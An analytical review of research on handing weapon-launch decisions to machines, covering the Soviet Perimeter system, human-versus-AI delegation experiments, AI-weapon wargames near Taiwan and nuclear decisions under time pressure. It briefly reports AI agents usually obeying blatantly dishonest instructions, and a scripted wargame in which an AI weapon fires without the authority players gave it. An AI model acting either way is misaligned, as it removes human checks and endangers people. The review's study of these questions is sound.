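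Some parts of this story are much better supported than others. The logs of the American ships record the explosives and the surfacing. The order about the torpedo comes from Orlov's memory, published about forty years later, and another submarine captain from the same mission doubted it. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have dived, believing that war had started. The captains also remembered their orders differently, so it isn't clear that Savitsky would have broken his by firing.

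Still, the men on the submarine had a nuclear weapon and no link to their leaders, so they had to guess whether their country was at war. That gives a leader good reason to fear granting such men authority to fire in advance, but a weaker reason to prefer a machine. A device that fired only after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil would not have fired that day, but one that treated explosions near the hull as an attack would have, and no officer like Arkhipov could have objected.

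### Whom did Perimeter replace?

Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand, checks for much the same two conditions that the American memorandum describes: a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the leadership. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, described its steps in a radio interview with Raz (2009). In a crisis, someone at the defence ministry has to turn it on. It then looks for evidence of a nuclear strike on the country. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), its sensors measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If it finds a strike, it checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership. It shuts off if it can, and otherwise passes authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker.

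This would be an odd design for a government that mainly feared disobedience, because the machine determines whether the leaders are dead, but a fairly low-ranking person still has to choose to launch. However, the system could reduce the number of people who had to obey. The Soviets had command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to clusters of nuclear missiles. If the nuclear missiles responded directly to the signal, a leader would need to trust only the people in the bunker and not every missile crew.

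People who have studied or worked on Perimeter explain it in different ways. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, Jordan Schneider interviews Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on Russian nuclear weapons. McGuire says Russia automated because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon" and have a less professional military. He says American leaders gain much less from automation because they are confident that their crews would carry out a launch order, which they train for extensively.

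Thompson thinks the Soviets built Perimeter mainly to restrain themselves. Soviet radar operators might mistake an eclipse or a flock of geese for American missiles, and the leaders believed they would have only about ten minutes to respond before they died. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because the system would ensure retaliation even if the missiles were real and killed them. If Thompson is right, the leaders distrusted their radars, and perhaps their own nerves, more than their officers. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich worked on perfecting the system, which went on combat duty in 1985. He told Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* that it removed "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

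McGuire is inferring the motives of another government, and Yarynich was describing a system he had helped to build. Recollections conflict even on what the Soviets deployed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published a study that the contractor BDM finished for the Pentagon in 1995, based on interviews with former Soviet officials. The officials discussed a fully automatic version, in which sensors would launch the command missiles without a decision by anyone in a bunker. General Andran Danilevich said the Soviets had explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several others said the automatic trigger was in place, to be switched on only in a crisis. BDM's analysts warned that time distorts memories and that people recall selectively.

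If Danilevich was right, Soviet leaders considered replacing the last officer and decided that they trusted the machine even less.

### Are autocrats more likely to automate?

McGuire's explanation of Perimeter fits a broader argument that autocrats have more reason to automate than elected leaders do. An autocrat who fears a coup will want to keep the power to launch in very few hands, which makes it easier for an enemy to destroy central control with one strike. The autocrat already suspects the officers who would have to act afterwards, and they may see no point in firing for a regime that no longer exists. Giving them usable weapons in advance is also dangerous, since they could turn that power against the autocrat. In the model, c, r and u all rise. A machine avoids these problems because it cannot plot a coup and will retaliate even if the autocrat is dead.

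But an autocrat who automates still relies on subordinates. Someone has to write the software, maintain the sensors and guard the switch, and any of these people could sabotage the system or take control of it. An autocrat can watch an officer, promote him, threaten his family or arrest him. None of this works on a machine, and few dictators could check its code themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz also think fear of losing control could discourage leaders from automating. The Soviet design fits this argument quite well, because the defence ministry kept control of the switch and a person in the bunker made the final choice.

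There are too few cases to settle the matter. McGuire knows of only one country with an automated system, the Soviet Union, and it differed from the United States in more than politics, since it also feared an American first strike and had unreliable warning of one. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, but doesn't specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry it out. If officers would, one of the world's most suspicious regimes has chosen predelegation to people. China, also an autocracy, joined the United States in 2024 in stating that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though such a statement is easy to make and hard for outsiders to check. Some American scholars, who had no particular complaint about the loyalty of American crews, have called for the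 United States to build its own Dead Hand, mainly because they think warning times are shrinking.

### Experiments on human and AI delegates

Candrian and Scherer (2022) tested the choice between a human delegate and an AI more directly in *Rise of the machines*, though not with leaders or weapons. Across three studies, people preferred delegating decisions to an AI over delegating them to another person, especially when the decisions involved losses. The researchers had predicted this partly because of social risk, the risk of depending on what another person chooses to do. Explaining how the delegate would decide made people more willing to delegate to a human but did not change their willingness to use the AI.

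Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a moral decision with real consequences. Participants could leave a $5 donation with a charity that would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to another participant, and the other half could hand it to an AI about which they learned almost nothing. Those who delegated never found out what the delegate chose.

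Among 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 percent when it was human. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the shares were 27.8 percent and 18.3 percent. In the first experiment, some participants had to choose which donation to destroy instead of which to give. This made no significant difference, so the study does not support Candrian and Scherer's finding that losses strengthen the preference for AI.

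In the larger experiment, some participants knew that their choice was hypothetical.

| Share who delegated | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| To another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| To an AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |

The gap between the two delegates was about 5 percentage points for hypothetical decisions and 14 for real ones. Wargames involve only hypothetical decisions, so they might understate how attractive a machine would be to a leader in a real crisis. A result about donations is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to be cautious in interpreting players' refusals to use a machine.

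The participants' reasons for delegating suggest something other than distrust of people. Of the students who delegated to the AI, 44 percent said it would make a better decision, and 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 27 students delegated to a human, and of these, 4 percent said the human would make a better decision and 44 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. In the larger experiment, people offered an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the decision was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech think some participants talked themselves into trusting the AI because they wanted to escape the decision. A leader could likewise cite unreliable officers while mainly wanting to avoid being the person who gave the order.

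*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same people considered delegating to a human and to an AI, with money at stake. Most chose to decide for themselves. Participants made too little use of either delegate, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to use the AI. The researchers suspect that what looks like aversion to algorithms is largely a wish to keep control. A leader who expects to lose contact cannot keep control, so deciding for oneself, the most popular choice in these experiments, would not be possible. An experiment that removed that option would come much closer to the leader's problem.

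Machines may also be more obedient than people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* describes experiments in which participants passed instructions to human or AI agents. When the instructions were blatantly dishonest, the human agents complied fully only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, while the AI models usually complied. A leader who worries about refusal might see this as a reason to use machines, but these humans were right to refuse. Every refusal is a loss in the model above because it assumes that the leader's orders are sound. When they are not, a subordinate who refuses a terrible order may be the last protection against a reckless leader.

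Delegating to a machine can also change how other people respond. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a game in which lenders could delegate the decision to lend, and were more willing to delegate it to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, and said this was because the lender had put in little effort. Officers might also feel less loyal if they learn that their leader has given their task to a machine, although nobody has tested this.

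None of these experiments varied how trustworthy the human delegate was. In Hüholt and Szech's study, the delegate was an anonymous stranger who could not refuse the task or go beyond it. No published wargame appears to have varied the loyalty of the players' subordinates either. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame planned to predelegate or automate, but they had no particular reason to doubt their officers, though they did have reason to doubt their communications.

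A new version of that game could test the effect of distrust by adding a handout. Some teams would read that a fifth of missile crews had ignored a launch order in a drill, some that a crew had armed its missiles without an order, and others that every drill had gone as planned. Every team could then authorise officers, a machine or nobody. If the model is right, reports of ignored orders should make teams more likely to authorise the machine, while a report of unauthorised arming should make them more likely to authorise nobody.

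## What do players choose when a weapon can fire on its own?

In the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game, the ships already carry a weapon that can fire on its own, and every team must recommend what it should be allowed to do. Players in the International Crisis Wargame who wanted a dead hand had to come up with the idea themselves. Lamparth and colleagues report on 214 players in 48 teams, drawn from universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government. Their paper is from October 2024, a month before Schneider and colleagues finished the series of games, so it may leave out some teams.

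The game has six roles, although the average team had four or five players. Five are senior officials in Washington, such as the deputy secretaries of defense and state, and the sixth is the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The president tells them to protect the lives of American service members first, then to limit damage to the ships, and then to avoid escalating the crisis. This order favours automatic fire, because a faster defence protects sailors and ships, and avoiding escalation comes last. All the human teams had the same priorities, so we cannot tell from their choices how much the order influenced them.

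### What can a team authorise?

Teams recommend rules of engagement, the instructions that tell forces when they may fire. The form has seven options, and a team can tick as many as it likes. Three of them are the AI system's settings: automatic fire, AI targeting with a human firing, or human control of both. The other four apply to the whole strike group:

- fire at Chinese vessels that come close, with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate
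- hold fire unless fired upon
- hold fire without the president's approval
- hold fire at all costs

Teams that tick automatic fire can therefore mean very different things, which a count of those ticks would hide. If a team also ticks "hold fire unless fired upon", the machine may fire only in response to an attack, though it still has to determine whether one has happened. If the team instead ticks the option to fire at nearby vessels, the machine might fire first. A team could also combine automatic fire with a requirement for the president's approval, perhaps meaning that the crew should prepare the system but wait for Washington to authorize its use.

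The form also doesn't specify which human decides to fire. An officer at a console on the ship might approve a shot within seconds. An admiral would take longer, and the president much longer, so requiring human approval could use up very little of the time available for defence or nearly all of it.

### Accuracy and training made no clear difference

The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy in assessing threats, either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent, and the level of training. In the basic training version, the system has passed a safety evaluation in simulation, the whole crew has taken a computer-based course, and part of the crew has practised on the system itself. In the better version, the crew is well trained and the evaluation has included stressful conditions very similar to those near Taiwan. The training treatment changes both the crew's skill and the realism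 of the tests, so even a clear effect would not have shown which of them mattered to the players.

Neither treatment significantly changed the human teams' choices. In an earlier version of the paper, Lamparth and colleagues studied 107 players in 21 teams and reported that accuracy tended to affect choices, but the effect was not statistically significant. It was still not significant with 48 teams, although that is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

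Lamparth and colleagues' paper does not give the share of human teams that chose each setting. It gives the differences between the human teams and language models that played the same game, but these show only that humans chose automatic fire less often than GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Lamparth and colleagues say their data are on GitHub, a code-sharing site, except for information that would violate the players' privacy.

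The result about accuracy is hard to interpret without those shares. If hardly any team chose automatic fire even with the more accurate weapon, lower accuracy could not have reduced the number much, and the result would suggest that teams firmly refused to let a machine decide. If nearly every team chose automatic fire, including those whose weapon misjudged up to 30 percent of threats, the result would be alarming. If the teams in each group split evenly, they disagreed about something other than the weapon's accuracy.

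Lamparth and colleagues classify all three AI settings as aggressive, so their measure of aggressiveness does not distinguish a team that left both decisions to humans from one that let the machine shoot. By this measure, human teams that chose an aggressive option in the first half of the game had a 94 percent chance of choosing one in the second half, compared with 65 percent for teams that chose a de-escalatory option. That suggests some consistency of temperament, but most of the options in the second half count as aggressive, even gathering foreign intelligence.

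### How good is a weapon that is right 95 percent of the time?

One possible reason accuracy mattered so little is that even the better weapon would make many mistakes in a standoff like this one. Suppose boats approach the American ships 300 times, only three of these approaches are real attacks, and the system is equally accurate with attacks and harmless approaches. These numbers are invented, but they show what the players' percentages could mean at sea.

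| Accuracy | Real attacks recognised, of 3 | Harmless approaches taken for attacks, of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 89 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 45 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 15 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 3 |

At 95 percent accuracy, about five out of six alarms would be false, and at 99 percent about half would be. An officer who checked each alarm could prevent many wrongful shots with either weapon. A team that reasoned this way would want a human in the loop whichever accuracy figure it had read. But the paper gives no evidence that players made this calculation, and some may have just thought that a person should answer for a decision to kill.

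The players also had nothing to compare the percentages with, because their briefing didn't say how often the overworked crews assessed threats correctly. A machine that was right 80 percent of the time would be much better than tired sailors who were right 60 percent of the time, but dangerously worse than sailors who were right 98 percent of the time. Giving teams both figures would test whether they delegate once they know that a machine outperforms people, which is closer to the choice a real commander faces.

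### The accident that every team gets

The second half of the game is set three days later, after hundreds of incidents between the two sides. An American destroyer linked to the AI system has opened fire on militia boats, causing significant Chinese casualties. People in China treat the dead as heroes, and social media users there call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies keep quiet, apparently waiting to see how Washington responds.

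Lamparth and colleagues explain that the president uses the weapon and sets it to fully automatic fire, whatever the team recommended. A team that wanted people to make every decision must therefore deal with the same deaths as a team that asked for automatic fire.

The researchers then vary China's response. Some teams learn that China is asserting control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and that Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take the island. Others learn that China has condemned the shooting and announced military exercises but also called for calm, and that the militia boats have moved away from the strike group. China's response did significantly change what the human teams chose to do next.

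The fixed script makes that finding more trustworthy, as in the International Crisis Wargame, because bold and cautious teams all face the same accident. This makes the game well suited to studying how officials manage a crisis after a machine kills people by mistake.

The game is much less suited to studying delegation. The researchers wrote the accident into the script, so it cannot show that automatic fire is dangerous. Players who recommended caution never find out whether it would have saved lives, and those who recommended automatic fire never see its advantages. The need for speed was the players' main reason for letting the machine fire, but no ship sinks because an officer took too long to approve a shot, so they experience only the "never" half of the always/never dilemma.

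The script also doesn't test whether people take authority back after a machine misuses it. The form for the second half lists military action, calling up reserves, diplomacy, economic measures, intelligence and cyber operations, but has no box for switching the system off or changing its setting. A team could write this into its overall plan, but one that didn't mention the weapon might have assumed that somebody would turn it off. Repeating the first form's seven options on the second form would show how many teams changed their minds, and whether teams that had trusted the machine changed theirs more often than the rest.

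A more ambitious version could let the team's choice affect the outcome. Automatic fire might make a wrongful shooting more likely, while requiring human approval might make losing a ship more likely. The organisers would have to invent the probabilities, and players' later decisions would partly reflect luck. But players would know they were choosing between two dangers, and the researchers could see which one they preferred to risk.

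### Advice that takes effect

Recommending automatic fire to a president is also different from ordering it. An adviser who urges restraint won't have to answer for a sunken ship, and one who urges boldness knows the president might still refuse. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an adaptation of the Hoover scenario, played at George Mason University in December 2023, that partly removed this difference. The organisers assumed that the president accepted the players' recommendations and that American forces carried them out faithfully. University staff played China and responded to each decision.

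In this version, a broken-down American destroyer was stranded near Taiwan, and Chinese vessels were keeping other American ships from reaching it. The team playing the deputies authorised the commander to use lethal force, but only as much as was necessary to reach and help the destroyer or to act in self-defence. If non-lethal means would do, the commander had to try them first. The team left the commander to decide what was necessary, as rules of engagement usually do. The game's list of responses included no AI weapon, so it didn't test whether the same people would have given a machine the same orders.

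The team later recommended escorting merchant ships through the strait and warned that the United States would defend Taiwan's main island, after which the players on the Chinese side backed down. In a parallel game against GPT-4, whose advice was more cautious, the Chinese side seized two small Taiwanese islands. This is weak evidence that threats work, since Jaffer and Jones report only one game, the players on the Chinese side were Americans, and the organisers had not fully separated them from the American team's discussions. Still, the scripted game lacks a live opponent who can react to the team's choices. If the scenario included an AI weapon, such an opponent could test how close the machine would let boats come, or back away because nobody could call it off.

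### A session on the Chinese side

The clearest account of what players chose is *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article by a journalist who took part in a later session of the game. The Hoover Institution held that session in Washington in autumn 2025. The players, a bipartisan group of staffers and specialists in China policy, acted as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised President Xi.

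Their problem was similar to the American one. US ships were closing in, the situation had become too complex for commanders to follow, and the head of the Chinese naval force wanted to switch on a similar AI system. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the system had been 95 percent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, Keating's group recommended using it with a human in the loop. Every other group did the same, and they kept to that decision however dangerous the crisis became.

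In Keating's group, the humans in the loop were the vice chairs, who would have to give a final order before the system fired. The group had valued the system because it could save seconds when ships were under attack, but sending each decision to a committee in Beijing would take far longer than the time saved. The group may have wanted the machine mainly to find threats and recommend responses, or it may not have thought through how its rule would work in battle. Asking players on a form who had to approve each shot, and how long they would have, could distinguish between these explanations.

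A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of those aboard. American politicians demanded retaliation, and the US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's. The malfunction was scripted and happened even though the players had chosen to keep a human in the loop, so Keating's remark that his group had not been cautious enough is a lesson from the story, not a finding. In the American version that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the accident would have happened even if players had recommended leaving all the decisions to humans.

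In Keating's account, the players withheld authority to fire and the machine fired anyway. The American game doesn't raise this danger, because there the president grants the machine that authority and it then uses it badly. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system "will not exceed the authority that it has been given". By that standard, the players never had control, although they had chosen the setting that was supposed to provide it. Engineers and testers would have to determine whether real systems are likely to fail like this, because a scripted malfunction is not evidence of its probability.

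This is one participant's report of one session. Keating had agreed not to name or directly quote the other players, and does not give the number of groups or describe what they discussed. People who work on policy in Washington have often heard officials promise to keep a human in the loop, so some players may have picked the answer that sounded responsible. The players were Americans imagining how Chinese officers think, and real Chinese officers might choose differently.

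Even so, the groups' agreement is informative, because the briefing gave them a reason to trust the machine and the crisis gave them a reason to hurry, yet none of them let it fire by itself. If the teams of 2023 and 2024 were equally unwilling, that would explain why accuracy made no significant difference to them, but we would need the missing shares to confirm it. Keating's groups were not hostile to the technology. His own group accepted the AI's help in assessing threats and withheld only the final decision to shoot.

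### Robots as bait

Players in a wargame used armed machines readily, at least when they were willing to lose them. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. American companies fought Russian companies, which are units that usually have one or two hundred soldiers. The researchers added robotic combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some fully autonomous, and wrote rules for their weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming.

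Players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. This makes sense because an enemy that destroys an uncrewed vehicle reveals its own position without killing anyone on board. But it shows only that players were willing to lose the vehicles, not that they trusted them to decide whom to shoot.

Opponents easily exploited the remotely operated vehicles' disadvantages compared with both the crewed and the fully autonomous ones. Regardless of how much commanders trust a machine's judgement, they have a practical reason to prefer autonomy, because an autonomous vehicle can carry on without the link to an operator that a remotely operated one needs. The concern resembles a government's fear of losing contact with its forces before a nuclear war, but on a smaller scale and in the middle of a fight.

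Throughout the two games, one a baseline and the other with AI added, players on both sides discussed the vehicles' limits and adjusted how they used them. They also identified limitations that engineers should reduce before commanders would be likely to accept such a system. Tarraf and colleagues recommend games like this to help operators and engineers work out together what a weapon must be able to do. The players accepted the vehicles conditionally, based on practice with particular ones in particular situations, whereas the deputies in the Taiwan game had to judge their weapon from a few lines in a briefing.

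## Does time pressure make people hand over the decision?

The deputies in the Taiwan game had one main reason to let the weapon fire by itself, which was that it would fire sooner. Many predictions about military AI rest on the same idea, that leaders will give up control because they won't have time to use it. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Weapons, and the computers that guide them, are getting faster.
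2. People cannot think fast enough to keep up.
3. The side that decides more slowly loses.
4. Leaders will therefore let machines decide.

Only the claim about faster weapons is purely about machines. Whether people can keep up depends on the task. A sailor may need seconds to confirm that a radar track is a missile, while a cabinet may need days to work out what a blockade means. The slower side often loses when a missile attacks a ship, but a government may lose nothing by taking a week to answer a blockade.

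The conclusion is a prediction about human choice, and it doesn't follow from the premises. A leader could agree that machines are faster and that speed wins battles, and still refuse to delegate because a fast mistake could start a war. A leader could also gain time by moving ships out of range or relying on weapons that can survive an attack. In the session of the Hoover game that Keating attended, every group kept a human in the loop despite having a reason to hurry.

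A short deadline could still change what people do. They might delegate in advance because they expect to have no time later. They might keep the decision but check a machine's advice less carefully, or they might fall back on a plan someone else prepared. Each of these effects needs separate evidence.

### Delegating before the clock starts

A leader who expects to have only minutes to respond to an attack can delegate the decision months earlier, with plenty of time to think. According to Thompson, Soviet leaders built Perimeter so they would not have to rush, and Eisenhower's authorisation covered attacks too sudden for anyone to consult him.

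Both cases fit the speed argument, but in both the leaders also faced the threat of an attack that would kill them or cut them off. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a shortage of time alone would have been enough to make them hand over the decision. The wargames don't help much either, because neither the International Crisis Wargame nor the Taiwan game was designed to compare teams with more and less time.

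A better test would give every team the same afternoon to plan. Some teams would learn that they would have three minutes to respond to an attack, and others that they would have an hour. Each team could authorise officers, a machine or nobody in advance. If the speed argument is right, the teams expecting three minutes should choose the machine more often.

### Checking advice with a timer running

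Researchers have studied how people use advice under time pressure far more than whether they hand over the decision. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how much people rely on AI, says there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people lean on outside tools, but the results of two studies it cites are more mixed.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with rules linking symptoms to treatments, so the task was a logic puzzle that needed no medical knowledge. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer. Others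 got a random mix, in which some puzzles came with no advice.

To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. Participants could continue after the 60 seconds ran out, but the timer turned red and went into negative numbers. In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them.

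The researchers then counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best:

| When participants saw the advice | Experiment 1, no timers | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| After their own answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

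The rise from 41 to 59 percent is the clearest sign that a deadline makes people less careful with advice. The rise from 51 to 56 percent in the first experiment was not statistically significant, perhaps because people who had worked against timers kept up the pace after they disappeared. Among people who got a random mix in the second experiment, the share fell slightly.

Following the AI more often also worked fairly well in this task. Half of its imperfect recommendations were still medicines that worked, which a person in a hurry can sensibly accept. In the second experiment, people who saw the advice with the puzzle cut their time from 76 to 41 seconds under pressure, while their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. The average score of a small group working without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. However, a wrong medicine for an imaginary alien does very little harm,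 while an officer who accepted a wrong target as readily could kill people.

When the advice arrives also matters. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to revise usually made them follow the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, also mentions research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their own answer for the AI's. This makes sense, because changing one's mind takes time. A short deadline may therefore make an officer more likely to follow advice that arrives before he has formed a view, and less likely to follow advice that arrives afterwards.

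In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited how long people could look at the evidence, but not how long they could take over their final decision. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8 percent after a ten-second look.

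Most of this could come from people making more mistakes under time pressure, rather than from greater trust in the machine. The averages that Hua and colleagues report imply that people's first answers were wrong about 37 percent of the time after seeing the faces for two seconds and 32 percent after ten, so the system had more errors to correct when people had less time.

Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors after a shorter look. Seeing a wrong verdict reduced their accuracy by 44 percent after a two-second look and by 31 percent after a ten-second look. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that people matched well without help, produced no significant effects.

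Even with the system's help, people were less accurate than the system itself. Their final answers were right 78 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how long they had looked, so they must have often overruled it when it was right. An armed force that adds a hurried human check to a very accurate machine could likewise lose much of that accuracy and still miss many of the machine's errors.

### Who relies more on the machine?

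*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a small effect of time pressure in pathology. The average weight that 28 participants gave to an AI's advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. Participants who were more confident in their unaided decisions relied on the AI slightly less.

Confidence made a much larger difference among the people matching faces. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer a third of the time if they had first been guessing, but only 7 percent of the time if they had been definite. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance indirectly, by leaving people less sure of what they have seen.

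Some people also rely on a machine whether or not they are in a hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who followed the AI too readily in the first half tended to do so in the second half, with or without timers. Under time pressure, these people scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice at once and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice at once. A rule that forces every officer to slow down would therefore help some and only delay the rest.

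Working with a machine doesn't always make up for lost time. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high, mostly because they missed more dangerous items. An automated aid did not improve accuracy overall, which was 86.3 percent with the aid and 88.3 percent without it. But Hua and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which a highly reliable aid did offset the harm from time pressure. People with the aid searched the X-rays less when they were short of time, which is fine as long as the aid stays reliable.

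In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its good advice. The researchers varied the stakes, not the time, so some people may have been slow because they already doubted the AI. Participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, which is worrying if it also holds for leaders in a crisis.

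None of these volunteers was a general or a president. They all had to give the final answer themselves, so the results can't show whether they would have preferred to let the machine answer for them.

### A president with fifteen minutes

The best-known study of nuclear decisions under a deadline did not involve AI. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear arms researcher, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's launch codes. *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021) describes what it was like to play the president.

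A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military aide leads the president to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 Russian missiles, probably heading for the silos that hold America's land-based nuclear missiles. They would kill an estimated 2 million Americans. A general points to a clock, which in Borger's session showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the president hasn't decided by the time it reaches zero. The aide then lays out three options:

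| Option | Targets in Russia | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
| Full-scale strike | Nuclear forces on a larger scale | 10 to 25 million |
| Widest strike | Also war industries and the leadership | 30 to 45 million |

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options, and that very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds launched, even though the simulation warned them of uncertainty and possible false alarms. She says they had seven or eight minutes instead of 15, perhaps counting only the time left for the decision.

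Most people used the prepared options, but the reason is less clear because time was only one of many pressures. Weiner suspected that some players chose an option just to end the ordeal. Borger could barely follow the briefing over the siren, with several people talking to him at once, and an aide asked him how he could face the country if he failed to respond.

Borger rejected all three options. He ordered a counterattack on Russia's remaining weapons, to begin only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real. Because he might be dead by then, the simulation's advisers suggested that he delegate launch authority to the vice president. His decision to wait had created the need to delegate, and he could delegate to a person rather than a machine.

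Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally with missiles on the way. They deposited transcripts of the sessions and participant interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), which other researchers could use to count how many people asked for an option they hadn't been offered. To measure the effect of the deadline, researchers would need to compare players who had 15 minutes with others who had, say, two hours.

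### Does a list of options need a deadline to work?

Weiner also tested the list of options separately, in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Weiner says those who switched to it would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. She concludes that they wanted to refuse but didn't have the presence of mind to say so.

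Another experiment, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues, suggests that a list of options can influence people's choices even when they face no missile attack. Participants considered a war against Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. More of them chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the list also included one that would kill two million than when the only alternative was not striking. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Shops use the same technique to sell popcorn and razors, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that leaders may be susceptible to it too.

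If a list can affect people answering a questionnaire this way, the players in the Nuclear Biscuit might have chosen one of the three strikes even with more time. A deadline probably strengthens this effect because the president has less time to think of alternatives. However, neither survey compared short deadlines with long ones.

Picking from a list also gives some control to whoever wrote it. In the American system, by Borger's account, military officers choose the options, and diplomats and ethicists have no part in it. A president who picks an option still formally makes the decision, but the planners have already ruled out almost everything else. If software drew up the list during the crisis, it would have the same influence, even though nobody had delegated the decision to it.

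### Can AI give leaders more time?

AI could also give leaders more time to decide, though so far it has been described mainly as shortening that time. Suppose a government has 15 minutes to decide and needs 10 of them to work out what its sensors show. If an AI can do that in 4, the leader has 11 minutes to think instead of 5. This helps only if the leader trusts the result enough not to spend the extra minutes checking it.

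In the Carnegie workshop on a Taiwan blockade, Chivvis and Kavanagh offered experts an imaginary AI assistant. The experts immediately asked about the system behind it and why it was making its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table. The assistant gave them another opinion to weigh, which took time.

AI used by people outside a government could slow its decisions further. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to check whether it was real while an angry public and Congress demanded a tougher response, and proof that it was fake might come too late to calm them. Chivvis and Kavanagh see some benefit in delay if it makes leaders question their assumptions, but they warn that it could leave the United States always reacting to its opponent's last move.

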